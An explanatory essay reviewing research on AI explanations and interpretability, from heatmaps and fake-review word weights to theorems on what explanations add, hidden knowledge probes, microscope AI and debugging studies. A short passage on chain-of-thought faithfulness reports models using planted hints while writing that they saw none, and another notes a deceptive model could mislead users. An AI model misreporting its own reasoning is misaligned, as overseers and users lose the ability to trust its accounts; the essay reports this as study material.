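# Can explanations of AI models teach people anything beyond the models' abilities?

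## What an explanation of a model is, and three things it is used for

Most AI models now in use are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that turn an input, such as a photograph or a chess position, into an output, such as a label or a move. The numbers are adjusted by training on examples. No programmer writes the rules that such a model follows, and reading the numbers does not reveal them, so researchers have devised ways to explain models. An explanation is any output meant to show a person why a model gave an answer or what the model has learned. Interpretability is the broader study of what a trained model has learned and how it computes its answers.

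Developers mostly want explanations so that they can repair a model, and users want them so that they can decide when to trust it. Some researchers also hope that people can learn from models. This raises two questions, whether people can learn something they did not know, and whether they can become able to do more than the model can. Suppose a model reads lung scans better than doctors because it responds to a sign that no doctor has noticed. A doctor who learns the sign from an explanation has learned something new. She may still read scans worse than the model if she has picked up only part of its skill, or better if she combines the sign with knowledge the model lacks.

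### Kinds of explanation

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that counted towards an answer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a well-known way of making one. It works on image networks whose later layers hold a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records how strongly some visual pattern shows up at each place in the picture. To explain the answer "tiger cat", a program works out how much the cat score $y$ would change if the value at each place $(i,j)$ of feature map $A^k$ rose slightly. It averages this over the $Z$ places in the grid, which gives one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets anything negative to zero (the operation called ReLU):

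$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result $L$ is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells for some common networks. On a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog. A viewer can see where the evidence was but not what it was. Selvaraju and colleagues had to combine their map with a finer-grained method to make the cat's stripes stand out.

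For text, the counterpart is a set of weights on words. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained models to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and highlighted the ten words that weighed most in each prediction. The word "Chicago" counted as evidence that a review was fake. The hotels were all in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city, whereas a real guest would name a particular place. But the weight on "Chicago" doesn't include this reason. Lai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had seen such highlighted examples. All of them were confused about why the words suggested a genuine or fake review, and they made up their own reasons to help them remember.

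Explanations can also be example cases. Lai and colleagues picked ten reviews that represented the patterns their model relied on, and showed each one with the model's prediction and the true answer. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant might learn that the same application with a slightly higher income would have been approved.

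Other researchers look for concepts inside the network. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", something compact that helps with a task. For example, a person who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. The researchers represent a concept as a direction in the space of a network's internal activity, and they searched for such directions in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They show people a concept using prototypes, which are examples that display it clearly.

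Lastly, language models can write out reasons in words. The text a model produces before its answer is called a chain of thought, and to most readers it will look more like an explanation than any heatmap does.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) points out that heatmaps, word weights and counterfactuals describe the model in the sense that a program calculates them from it. They can still describe it badly. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work in which different methods for explaining text classifiers gave very different results. Concept directions also come from the model, though a search for them will miss any concept that the network stores in a more complex form. Example cases come only partly from the model. The model determines which cases appear, but the true answer beside each one is a fact about hotels and their guests, and people could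 learn from it without a model.

A model's written reasons justify its answer, but may not describe how the model reached it. Reasons that do are called faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine to produce the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful when the question shapes the text and the text shapes the answer, and unfaithful when the question can settle the answer without the text. Experimenters can detect unfaithful reasoning by planting a hint in the question. Models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their stated reasons, according to studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models wrote "I don't see any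 hints in this question" when they had demonstrably used the hint. However, reasoning tends to be faithful where the model needs it to do the task. People can also give explanations for wrong answers, as *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) notes.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to repair a model needs a description of what it does. A student may be content with a justification they can check, because a valid proof teaches the same mathematics whether or not the model arrived at the theorem that way.

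### The scheme of 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues argued that the purpose of an explanation depends on how skilled the model is compared with people. Where a model is much weaker than people, as models were at answering questions about pictures in 2016, explanations help researchers find its failures. Where a model is on a par with people and ready for use, as in sorting images into familiar categories, the goal is "appropriate trust", which means that users follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Where a model is much stronger than people, as in chess or Go, the goal is machine teaching, in which the machine teaches people to make better decisions. Their own user studies dealt with telling classes apart and with trust, and left teaching as a future possibility.

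The scheme treats skill as one number, so every model sits below, level with or above "humans", though it is not obvious which humans. A model that only equals specialists is far ahead of students, and Lai and colleagues remark that a model built to copy experts may contain knowledge that is new to novices. Skill is also uneven within a single field. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, holds that machines are superhuman at search, calculation and formally checked deduction, but that human scientists remain better at the tacit side of experiments and at judging which questions are important. A single number is a little misleading even in chess, where Schut and colleagues cite evidence that AlphaZero, despite its strength, may be open to adversarial perturbations, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model go wrong.

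If that is right, people still need to look for failures in a very strong model, and the scheme is also wrong to assume that each level of skill has only one use. A web essay, *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, gives a looser list of uses: collaborating on a task, debugging, certifying a model's overall behaviour, and teaching people. Only teaching depends on the model outperforming people. This arrangement seems better because a developer can both debug a model and learn from it.

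A model that is stronger than people may still have nothing to teach them. Schut and colleagues distinguish three sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. Early chess engines used human chess knowledge and won because they could examine far more lines of play. An explanation of such an engine might teach a grandmaster little except to calculate more.

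### Whether there is anything to learn

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments by Lai and colleagues, divides tasks by where the right answers come from. In an emulation task, people already know the answers, and developers build the model to reproduce them. In object recognition, the standard example, people label the photographs, so a model that disagrees with the labels is wrong by definition. The survey therefore describes human performance as the upper bound. An explanation of such a model can help to fix the model, but it will not teach the people who wrote the labels anything new about what a dog looks like.

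In a discovery task, the answers come from the world, and people do not reliably know them. Examples are whether a defendant on bail went on to commit a crime, or whether the writer of a review ever stayed at the hotel. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) cites a finding that simple classifiers spot fake reviews about 90% of the time, while people do no better than chance. A model can pick up patterns in such a task that nobody has noticed, and an explanation might pass them on. It might equally pass on a quirk of the data. "Chicago" is partly a quirk, because it is no use for judging reviews of hotels in Boston. Chen and colleagues treat emulation and discovery as two ends of a spectrum. This division does not match the 2016 scheme, because a model can be worse than people at a discovery task overall and still contain a pattern that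 they lack.

Schut and colleagues express a similar idea with sets, where M is machine knowledge and H is human knowledge. M∩H is the knowledge shared by both, H−M is the knowledge only people have, and M−H is machine-unique knowledge. They illustrate M−H with move 37 in the match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

The report's two questions concern different regions of these sets. Learning something new means moving part of M−H, what only the model knows, into H. Ending up with more than the model has also depends on H−M, what only people know. A person who learns a piece of M−H and keeps their knowledge from H−M has a combination that the model lacks. By this standard, surpassing the model in knowledge is almost too easy. Surpassing it in performance is harder, because AlphaZero chooses its moves using a large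 search through possible continuations, and a grandmaster who has learned one of its ideas still cannot search like that.

### With the model and without it

In 1988 Donald Michie, an early British AI researcher, proposed three criteria for machine learning, the strictest of which requires a system to teach people. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes all three. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in symbolic form, for instance as a logical rule. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach the rule to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

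Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, turn the ultra-strong criterion into a subtraction. One group briefly studies examples, another group briefly studies the machine's output, and both then work on new cases "without further sight" of the material. If $\tau_h$ is the average score after self-study and $\tau_{ex}$ the average score after the explanation, the effect of the explanation is

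$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h$$

The difference can be negative. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that some explanations of a simple game left people worse at it than those who had worked it out for themselves. The game was a disguised version of noughts and crosses, which shows that a system can count as ultra-strong by teaching a strategy people have known for generations, and that its pupils may still play much worse than it does.

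Michie's criterion does capture the difference between learning and being helped. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines assisted performance as what a person achieves while the AI is available, and unaided performance as what the person can do alone afterwards. The researchers measured both at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 336 medical trainees took a workshop on ten cases and then judged whether 30 chest scans showed cancer. They randomly assigned trainees to have a model's help in the workshop, during the test, in both or in neither. The help consisted of an outline around the suspicious spot, a probability of cancer and seven measurements.

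| Average accuracy | Test without the model | Test with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without the model | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with the model | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Help during the test added 7.7 percentage points for trainees who had not used the model before, but they could have gained those points by copying its answers. The workshop alone added 3.2 points, and that gain is learning, because these trainees could not consult the model when they read the test scans. The gain is small, and we can't attribute it to explanation in particular, because the help combined the model's verdict with its outline and measurements. The model got 25 of the 30 scans right, or 83.3%, which was higher than any group's average.

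In other studies, the AI's help had less lasting benefit. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a common way to test for this, which is to compare people before they get the AI, while they have it and after they lose it. In a board-game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with an assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of 64 discs, against 21.5 for players without one, but had no reliable advantage in later rounds played alone. Those who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) recounts a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school pupils who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than pupils who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided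 this harm.

Testing people without the model is a better way to find out whether they have learned than asking them. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, warn that a simplified explanation can make people feel they understand without having learned. Of the 400 people who took Lai and colleagues' tutorials on fake reviews, 74% called the tutorial useful. Working alone afterwards, participants judged about 60% of the reviews correctly, when guessing would get 50%.

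## Theory: what an explanation can tell people that the model's answers do not

The trainees at the Chinese hospital saw a model's answer and its outline of the suspicious spot together, so we can't tell from their scores what the outline added. Chen and colleagues used mathematics to study what a person who has already seen a model's answer can gain from an explanation of it. They concluded that the person gains nothing unless they have some knowledge of the task themselves.

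### The theorems

Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. For any case $x$, let $f(x)$ be the true answer and $g(x)$ the model's answer. The model error $z$ equals 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree:

$$z(x) = \mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq g(x)]$$

People have only an approximation of each function, written $f^H$, $g^H$ and $z^H$, where $H$ is a person's task knowledge. For someone diagnosing prostate cancer, $H$ might include where the prostate is and how dark a tumour tends to look on a scan. It can also include mistaken beliefs. Researchers can measure the approximations by asking people to judge a case, to guess what the model will answer, or to say whether its answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and every quantitative measure in them was a form of one of these three.

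An explanation $E$ is calculated from the model. For example, the heatmap formula of Selvaraju and colleagues uses the network and the photograph but not the correct label.

Before people see the model's answer to a case, an explanation computed from $g$ alone can help them guess it (Theorem 1). After they see the answer, such an explanation can't further improve their judgement of the truth, or of whether the model is wrong, unless we assume something about their task knowledge (Theorem 2). Complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone, is therefore impossible in a discovery task without such an assumption (Corollary 2.1).

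Theorem 1 is easy to believe, because $E$ comes from $g$ and so carries information about it. The proof of Theorem 2 has a trivial half and an interesting half. In an emulation task the person already knows the truth. Once they see the model's answer they also know whether it is wrong, and an explanation has nothing left to add. In a discovery task the person doesn't know the truth. But someone who had the whole model and the case in front of them could do the explanation's calculation themselves, so $E$ can't contain anything about the true answer $Y$ that the model and the case $X$ do not:

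$$P(Y \mid X, g, E) = P(Y \mid X, g)$$

This isn't quite enough, because users have the model's answer and not the whole model. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the answer is the best guess at the truth that $g$ can provide for that case. People who know nothing about the task can then do no better than accept the answer, whatever the explanation contains. If they always accept it, they score the same as the model.

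The theorem's claim about model error holds for yes-or-no judgements about whether the model is wrong, but not for degrees of doubt. Suppose a model calls two reviews fake, one with a probability of 51% and the other with 99%, and these percentages are accurate. A reader with no task knowledge now knows which answer is less certain. The reader should still accept both answers, since both probabilities are above 50%, but could use the difference to choose which review to have investigated.

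Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who reads no human language and has to sort texts by topic. A model labels a text "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with this label, and can use that to predict the model's answers, but it cannot tell whether the connection is correct.

The alien has still learned something. If it remembers "basketball", it will sort some new texts correctly without the model, where previously it would have guessed. Theorem 1 allows people to learn $g$, and if $g$ is mostly right, they also learn much of $f$ by doing so. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't prevent people from learning something new from a model, but it does rule out people without task knowledge surpassing the model. Chen and colleagues also conclude that however many predictions such people see, their understanding cannot exceed the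 model's.

### An experiment with hidden labels

Chen and colleagues created a group without task knowledge by hiding what the data meant. They asked 242 American adults, recruited online, whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year, given the person's age and education. Participants also saw a prediction and were told which of the two features mattered more to it. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves so that they could control both. For 106 participants, the features appeared only as "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the predictions 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the 136 participants who saw the real names.

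Half of the predictions deliberately contradicted common sense, for example that someone with a master's degree earned less than $50,000 and someone who left school after middle school earned more. People who could read the labels had reason to reject these predictions, and mostly did. The 70 people who had said beforehand that education matters more than age, and that both raise income, agreed with 22–25% of them.

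This result reflects the predictions more than the explanations. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the researchers compared profiles with identical, sensible predictions. The same 70 people agreed with the predictions 90.71% of the time when the explanation pointed to education, as they expected, and 83.57% when it pointed to age. So an explanation that clashed with their beliefs made them more doubtful, but much less than a clashing prediction did.

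The profiles were invented and had no true incomes, so the study measured agreement, not accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the theorems directly. Participants also departed from what the theory recommends. Those who saw only "feature A" and "feature B" had almost no basis for their own judgment, but they still overruled the model nearly three times in ten.

### What it takes to beat the model

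To illustrate the corollary, suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user overrules it on 15 of them, 10 of which were errors. This corrects the 10 errors but makes 5 right answers wrong, so the user and model together get 80 + 10 − 5 = 85 right. If the user had picked the 15 cases at random, about 3 would have been errors and 12 right answers, and together they would have got about 80 + 3 − 12 = 71 right.

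In general, a user who overrules $n$ answers, of which $k$ are errors, changes the score by $2k - n$. They gain only if more than half of those answers are wrong, which is hard to achieve when four answers in five are right. Under the assumptions of Theorem 2, the explanation can't pick out such a group of answers by itself, so the gain of 5 has to come from the user's task knowledge.

The condition also gets harder to meet as models improve. The user in the example caught half of the errors (10 of 20) and wrongly overruled one right answer in 16 (5 of 80). If the same user worked with a model that is right on 95 of 100 cases, and these rates stayed the same, the user would correct 2 or 3 errors and spoil about 6 right answers. The pair would then be right on about 92 cases, fewer than the model alone, even though the same knowledge improved the weaker model's results.

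Explanations can still matter here, because they can give people a reason to use what they already know. Chen and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. An explanation may show that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as a defendant's race in a prediction of reoffending. Or it may show that the model used a relevant fact in the wrong direction, such as by treating more education as a sign that someone will reoffend. A judge may already know that this is backwards, but without the explanation would have no reason to apply that knowledge to the prediction.

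Another way to avoid the theorem's limit is to include information about the true answers in the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest showing a track record beside it, such as how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important word. Suppose the task were to say whether a text is about sports, and the model's answers that relied on "basketball" had been right only 40% of the time. The alien could outperform the model by reversing those answers, without understanding a word. The track record comes from comparing the model's answers with the true ones, so it isn't an explanation computed from $g$ alone.

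### Knowledge that a model holds but does not express

The theorem also needs the model's answer to be the best that its contents allow. For language models this is often false.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three fairly small models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model, added the right answer if it had not come up, and ranked the answers by several different scores. Their measure of knowledge, $K$, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one ranks higher. Some scores used only what an outsider can observe, which is the probability the model gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another score came from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers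 trained to recognise correct answers from the activity inside the network.

The probe ranked the answers better for all three models. The average gap in $K$ was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Gemma never produced the dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it.

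So a person who knew nothing about buses would do better with the probe's ranking than with Gemma's answer. I think this is a counterexample to Theorem 2's assumption rather than to its reasoning, because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions to which they had the true answers, so the ranking does not come from $g$ alone. Anyone who has such a probe can also attach it to the model. When the researchers let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. The model with the probe attached is a new, slightly better $g$, to which the theorem applies again.

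Larger models have the same weakness. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested separately whether models had stored each fact and whether they could retrieve it. To test storage, they gave the model the passage leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply what came next. To test retrieval, they asked about the fact in both directions, for example where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to retrieve between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first, and 11–12% with reasoning.

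Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from rarely read Wikipedia pages as from popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but without reasoning it could retrieve only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Questions that reversed the order of the original text were also harder, unless they were multiple-choice.

Calderon and colleagues suspect that much "hidden knowledge" is knowledge that a model can retrieve in some contexts but not others. If so, people may not need interpretability to find it, because they can rephrase the question or let the model reason at length before it answers. The facts in both studies also came from public reference works, so they are knowledge that models and people share. The studies show that a model's answer can understate what the model contains, which is enough to disprove the assumption, but they are not evidence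 that models contain facts that no person knows.

### When the explanation changes the person

The theorem also holds the person's knowledge fixed. Chen and colleagues point out an exception in which an explanation may expand $H$, so that the person knows more when approaching the next case. Their example is the word "Chicago" in fake hotel reviews.

They use the word "Chicago" twice, for opposite purposes. In one passage the word is irrelevant, and a sensible reader who sees it highlighted will trust the prediction less. In another, the reader works out why people who invent a stay name the city, and so learns something about fake reviews. For reviews like those the model learned from, the suspicious reader is mistaken, because the word does predict fakes there. Both readers saw the same explanation, but each supplied their own reason why the word was highlighted.

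So even the exception depends on task knowledge, in this case about how people lie. But a reader who understands why "Chicago" suggests that a review is fake could go beyond the model and expect "Boston" to suggest the same about a review of a Boston hotel. The model has only its weight on "Chicago". Chen and colleagues' theory allows for people to make this inference but doesn't show that anyone does, and the experiments with fake reviews suggest that most people don't.

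A formula that scientists derive from a network sometimes predicts new data better than the network does. This may be because scientists who prefer a simple formula are adding their own belief that the thing they study follows a simple law.

The model doesn't have to be better than people for this to work. Suppose a doctor is sure about 80 of 100 scans and right about 78 of those. She guesses on the other 20 and gets 10 right, for a total of 88. A model gets only 70 of the 100 right because it relies on a single faint sign, one she has never heard of. If the sign works as well on her 20 difficult scans as on the rest, she can use it there and get 14 right. Her total rises to 92, which is more than she or the model gets alone.

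The doctor could have got the same result by copying the model's answers on the 20 scans, but an explanation lets her look for the sign herself when the model isn't there. She also needs to know which scans she is unsure about, which is again task knowledge. If she relied on the sign for every scan, her score would drop to 70. Under the 2016 scheme, this model would fall under debugging because it is much worse than the doctor.

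### Whether stronger models are easier to understand

The theory so far assumes that people can understand an explanation once they have it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes a conjecture by Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, about how a model's strength affects how easy it is to understand. The simplest models, such as a linear regression with a handful of coefficients, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. As models get stronger still, their concepts become clearer. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until models reach about human level, after which they would remain crisp but become "quite alien".

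If the curve is right, people should find it easiest to learn from models slightly better than they are. Commenting on evhub's post, Olah guessed that the Go program AlphaGo Zero must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could still understand them with effort, and expected that useful abstractions would take more and more effort to understand as models improved. He also mentioned that studying image classifiers had taught him more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart. This is only an anecdote, but it is an example of someone learning from the inside of a network, even though the network's task was emulation. Olah apparently didn't know the breeds already, as the people who label dog photographs do.

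Daniel Filan, reviewing evhub's post a year later, thought the evidence for the curve was weak. The concepts in image classifiers may look human, but researchers did not know how the networks built them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, the result often looks like nothing recognizable, which suggests that they have misunderstood what the neuron represents. Filan also objected that a clear concept may still be hard to find, since neuroscientists can't identify people's concepts from the brain's wiring even though other people understand those concepts easily.

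*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compares several hundred image models with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region they use to recognise objects. More accurate models predicted the brain's responses better up to a point, but among the strongest models, the more accurate ones predicted them worse. EVA-02, a model from 2023 that beats people at classifying photographs, matched the monkeys' brains only as well as a small network from 2019 did.

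This is roughly what Olah's conjecture would predict, if being less like a primate brain means being more alien to people. That assumption is doubtful, because the comparison measures how well a model's internal activity predicts the activity of neurons, and a model could do badly on it while using concepts that people would grasp easily. None of these sources measured how long people take to understand the concepts of models at different levels of skill, which is what the conjecture is about.

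### Reading a model instead of using it

Olah's circle at OpenAI also had a more ambitious idea, which his colleague Nick Cammarata named "microscope AI". Developers would train a model to predict some data but never let it act on the world. Researchers would then inspect its internals to find out what it had learned, and people would use those insights to make their own decisions. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* uses Google Translate as an example. The product gives people translations, whereas microscope AI would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge the system had learned.

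The motive for using a model as a microscope was safety. In the discussion below evhub's post, Steven Byrnes argued that a microscope would not model the consequences of its own outputs, and so would not manipulate its users. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that developers still have to train the model and that only the way people use it afterwards makes it a microscope, so any danger in the training would remain.

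In the theorems' terms, people using a microscope get explanations but not the model's answers. This can work under Theorem 1, since people can learn $g$ from explanations. In practice they would have to learn a large part of $g$, a much higher standard than a heatmap has to meet, because they could not use the model's answer where they didn't understand enough to find their own.

Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with systems that act. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, agrees that economic incentives favor systems that act, and adds that people hardly ever learn by looking inside a model. For example, Go players study the moves that programs make, not their weights. Filan had already said that Go players had learned from the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning, but that he knew of nothing they had learned from the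 networks' internals. An earlier investigation of AlphaZero's network looked only for concepts that a chess engine already used, so it could not have found new ones. Charbel-Raphaël and Filan both made their criticisms before Schut and colleagues published their search for new concepts in AlphaZero, which was designed to fill this gap.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* also argues that microscope AI could not work even in principle, or at least not safely. People can already look up knowledge that is on the internet. Finding knowledge that isn't there usually takes experiments or active exploration, and a system that does those things is an agent, not a microscope. The remaining possibility is knowledge that is implicit in the data but that nobody has written down. Charbel-Raphaël suspects that only a dangerously capable model could extract this by passive training.

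I find this last step unconvincing for narrow models. A simple classifier that spots fake reviews has extracted a pattern people had missed, and it is neither an agent nor dangerous. The argument is stronger for deep theoretical knowledge, such as a new branch of mathematics, which is the kind of example the essay is concerned with. Richard Ngo, replying to Charbel-Raphaël, rejected the whole style of reasoning, arguing that major breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine in advance. He may be right, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any line of research.

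Companies have since taken up the idea for scientific models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* raises the possibility of recovering new principles of biology from models trained on millions of genetic sequences, and predicts that extracting insights from superhuman models will become one of the main ways of doing science. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in this prediction.

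*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) makes a rival proposal, that language models teach people by explaining themselves in conversation while tracking what the user knows and finds confusing. The paper draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks that are slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. A chess model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and set puzzles that introduce an unfamiliar idea in small steps.

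The theorems leave out the possibility of adapting an explanation to its reader. In Chen and colleagues' framework, current methods compute the same explanation for every reader, so it connects with $H$ only by chance. A tutor that asks questions can find out what is in $H$ and build on it, but the user has to trust much of what the model says. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead users and that a conversation may miss important parts of a model's behaviour, and they recommend inspecting the internals where the stakes are high. They also expect such teaching to be hard to evaluate, because each user's replies change the explanation they receive.

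## Debugging studies: explanations of models that fall short of people

Suppose a model that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies labels a husky as a wolf. Its developer can see that the label is wrong, but not why. A heatmap that highlights the snow behind the dog shows the reason, because the developer knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. Debugging with explanations relies on the developer already knowing the right answer, or at least what it should depend on. The developer finds the error by comparing that knowledge with what the explanation shows the model used.

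The developer learns where the model goes wrong, which is information the model lacks. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because the developer already knew about snow and the heatmap only gave a reason to use that knowledge. But the developer has learned only about the model and nothing new about wolves.

### Snow, hairstyles and asthma

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built this faulty classifier on purpose. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the answers were wrong, one for a husky in snow and the other for a wolf without snow. The students then saw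 the same pictures with explanations from LIME. This method makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results to find which parts of the input most affected the answer.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Nearly half had suspected the snow from the two mistakes alone. Afterwards, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

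Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is better evidence, because it measured the repaired model instead of people's opinions of it. They trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in old internet discussion groups. It classified 94.0% of held-back posts correctly but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects, because it relied on clues such as message headers and authors' names. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, looked at ten posts with ten highlighted words each and marked the words that the model should ignore, which took each person less than four minutes. The researchers retrained the model without those words and showed the result to new people, for three rounds. The final models did much better on the web pages, which the participants didn't know existed. The participants could not have built the classifier,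 but they could help correct it because they knew that an author's name is poor evidence about religion.

Selvaraju and colleagues asked whether people can tell from heatmaps which of two models is better when both give the same answers. They compared the image network VGG-16 with the weaker AlexNet, using only pictures that both had labelled correctly. For each picture, 54 online workers saw one visualization from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability, from −2 if AlexNet seemed clearly more reliable to +2 if VGG-16 did. The average rating was 1.27 when the visualizations combined Grad-CAM with a finer-grained method, and 1.00 with the finer-grained method alone.

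The workers could see what was in each picture, so they presumably preferred the network whose visualization fitted the object better. That worked for this pair of networks, the only pair the study compared. The visualizations were also fairly hard to read. In a separate test, 43 workers saw visualizations of pictures that contained two kinds of object and said which kind each visualization showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with the combined method and 44.44% with the finer-grained one, while guessing would be right about half the time.

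Selvaraju and colleagues also used heatmaps to fix a VGG-16 model they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training set was the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine, and the model got 82% right on test pictures. The heatmaps covered people's faces and hairstyles, and the model was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The heatmaps gave the researchers a reason to count the men and women in the training pictures, though anyone could have done this without heatmaps. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained model got 90% right on a more balanced test set.

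A well-known case from medicine takes more knowledge to judge. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule was true of the hospital records, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of the rule could have killed some of them. The team also decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what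 other patterns of this kind it contained.

The asthma rule was accurate on the records. It correctly predicted who would die given the care they received, but the hospital needed to know who would be safe without that care. More testing against the same records could not have exposed this problem. The doctors found it because they could read the rule and knew something about asthma that the records did not contain. They could also have learned from the rule, since it is evidence that intensive care works well for these patients.

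### Faults that nobody was looking for

The snow was easy to recognize once a student saw it marked. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a harder case, where users do not know what fault to look for or whether there is one. They planted faults in image models by altering the training pictures. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children below the age of puberty, so that a model could identify this group from the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

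In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether a classifier of dog breeds was ready for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible faults. People who weren't warned gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions. The median was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation tested: a heatmap, a list of the most influential training pictures, and a concept method called TCAV. So the explanations lowered people's ratings but didn't lead them to reject the model. With the training pictures, sound models also got a 3, so the pictures didn't help people tell good models from bad ones.

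A warning helped only the people who used TCAV, whose median rating for a faulty model fell to 2. TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the user has named, such as stripes, so it cannot find a fault that nobody has thought of. In separate tests on the X-ray models, TCAV missed the blurred background even when the researchers named it. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, often marking the hospital tag in models that did not rely on it.

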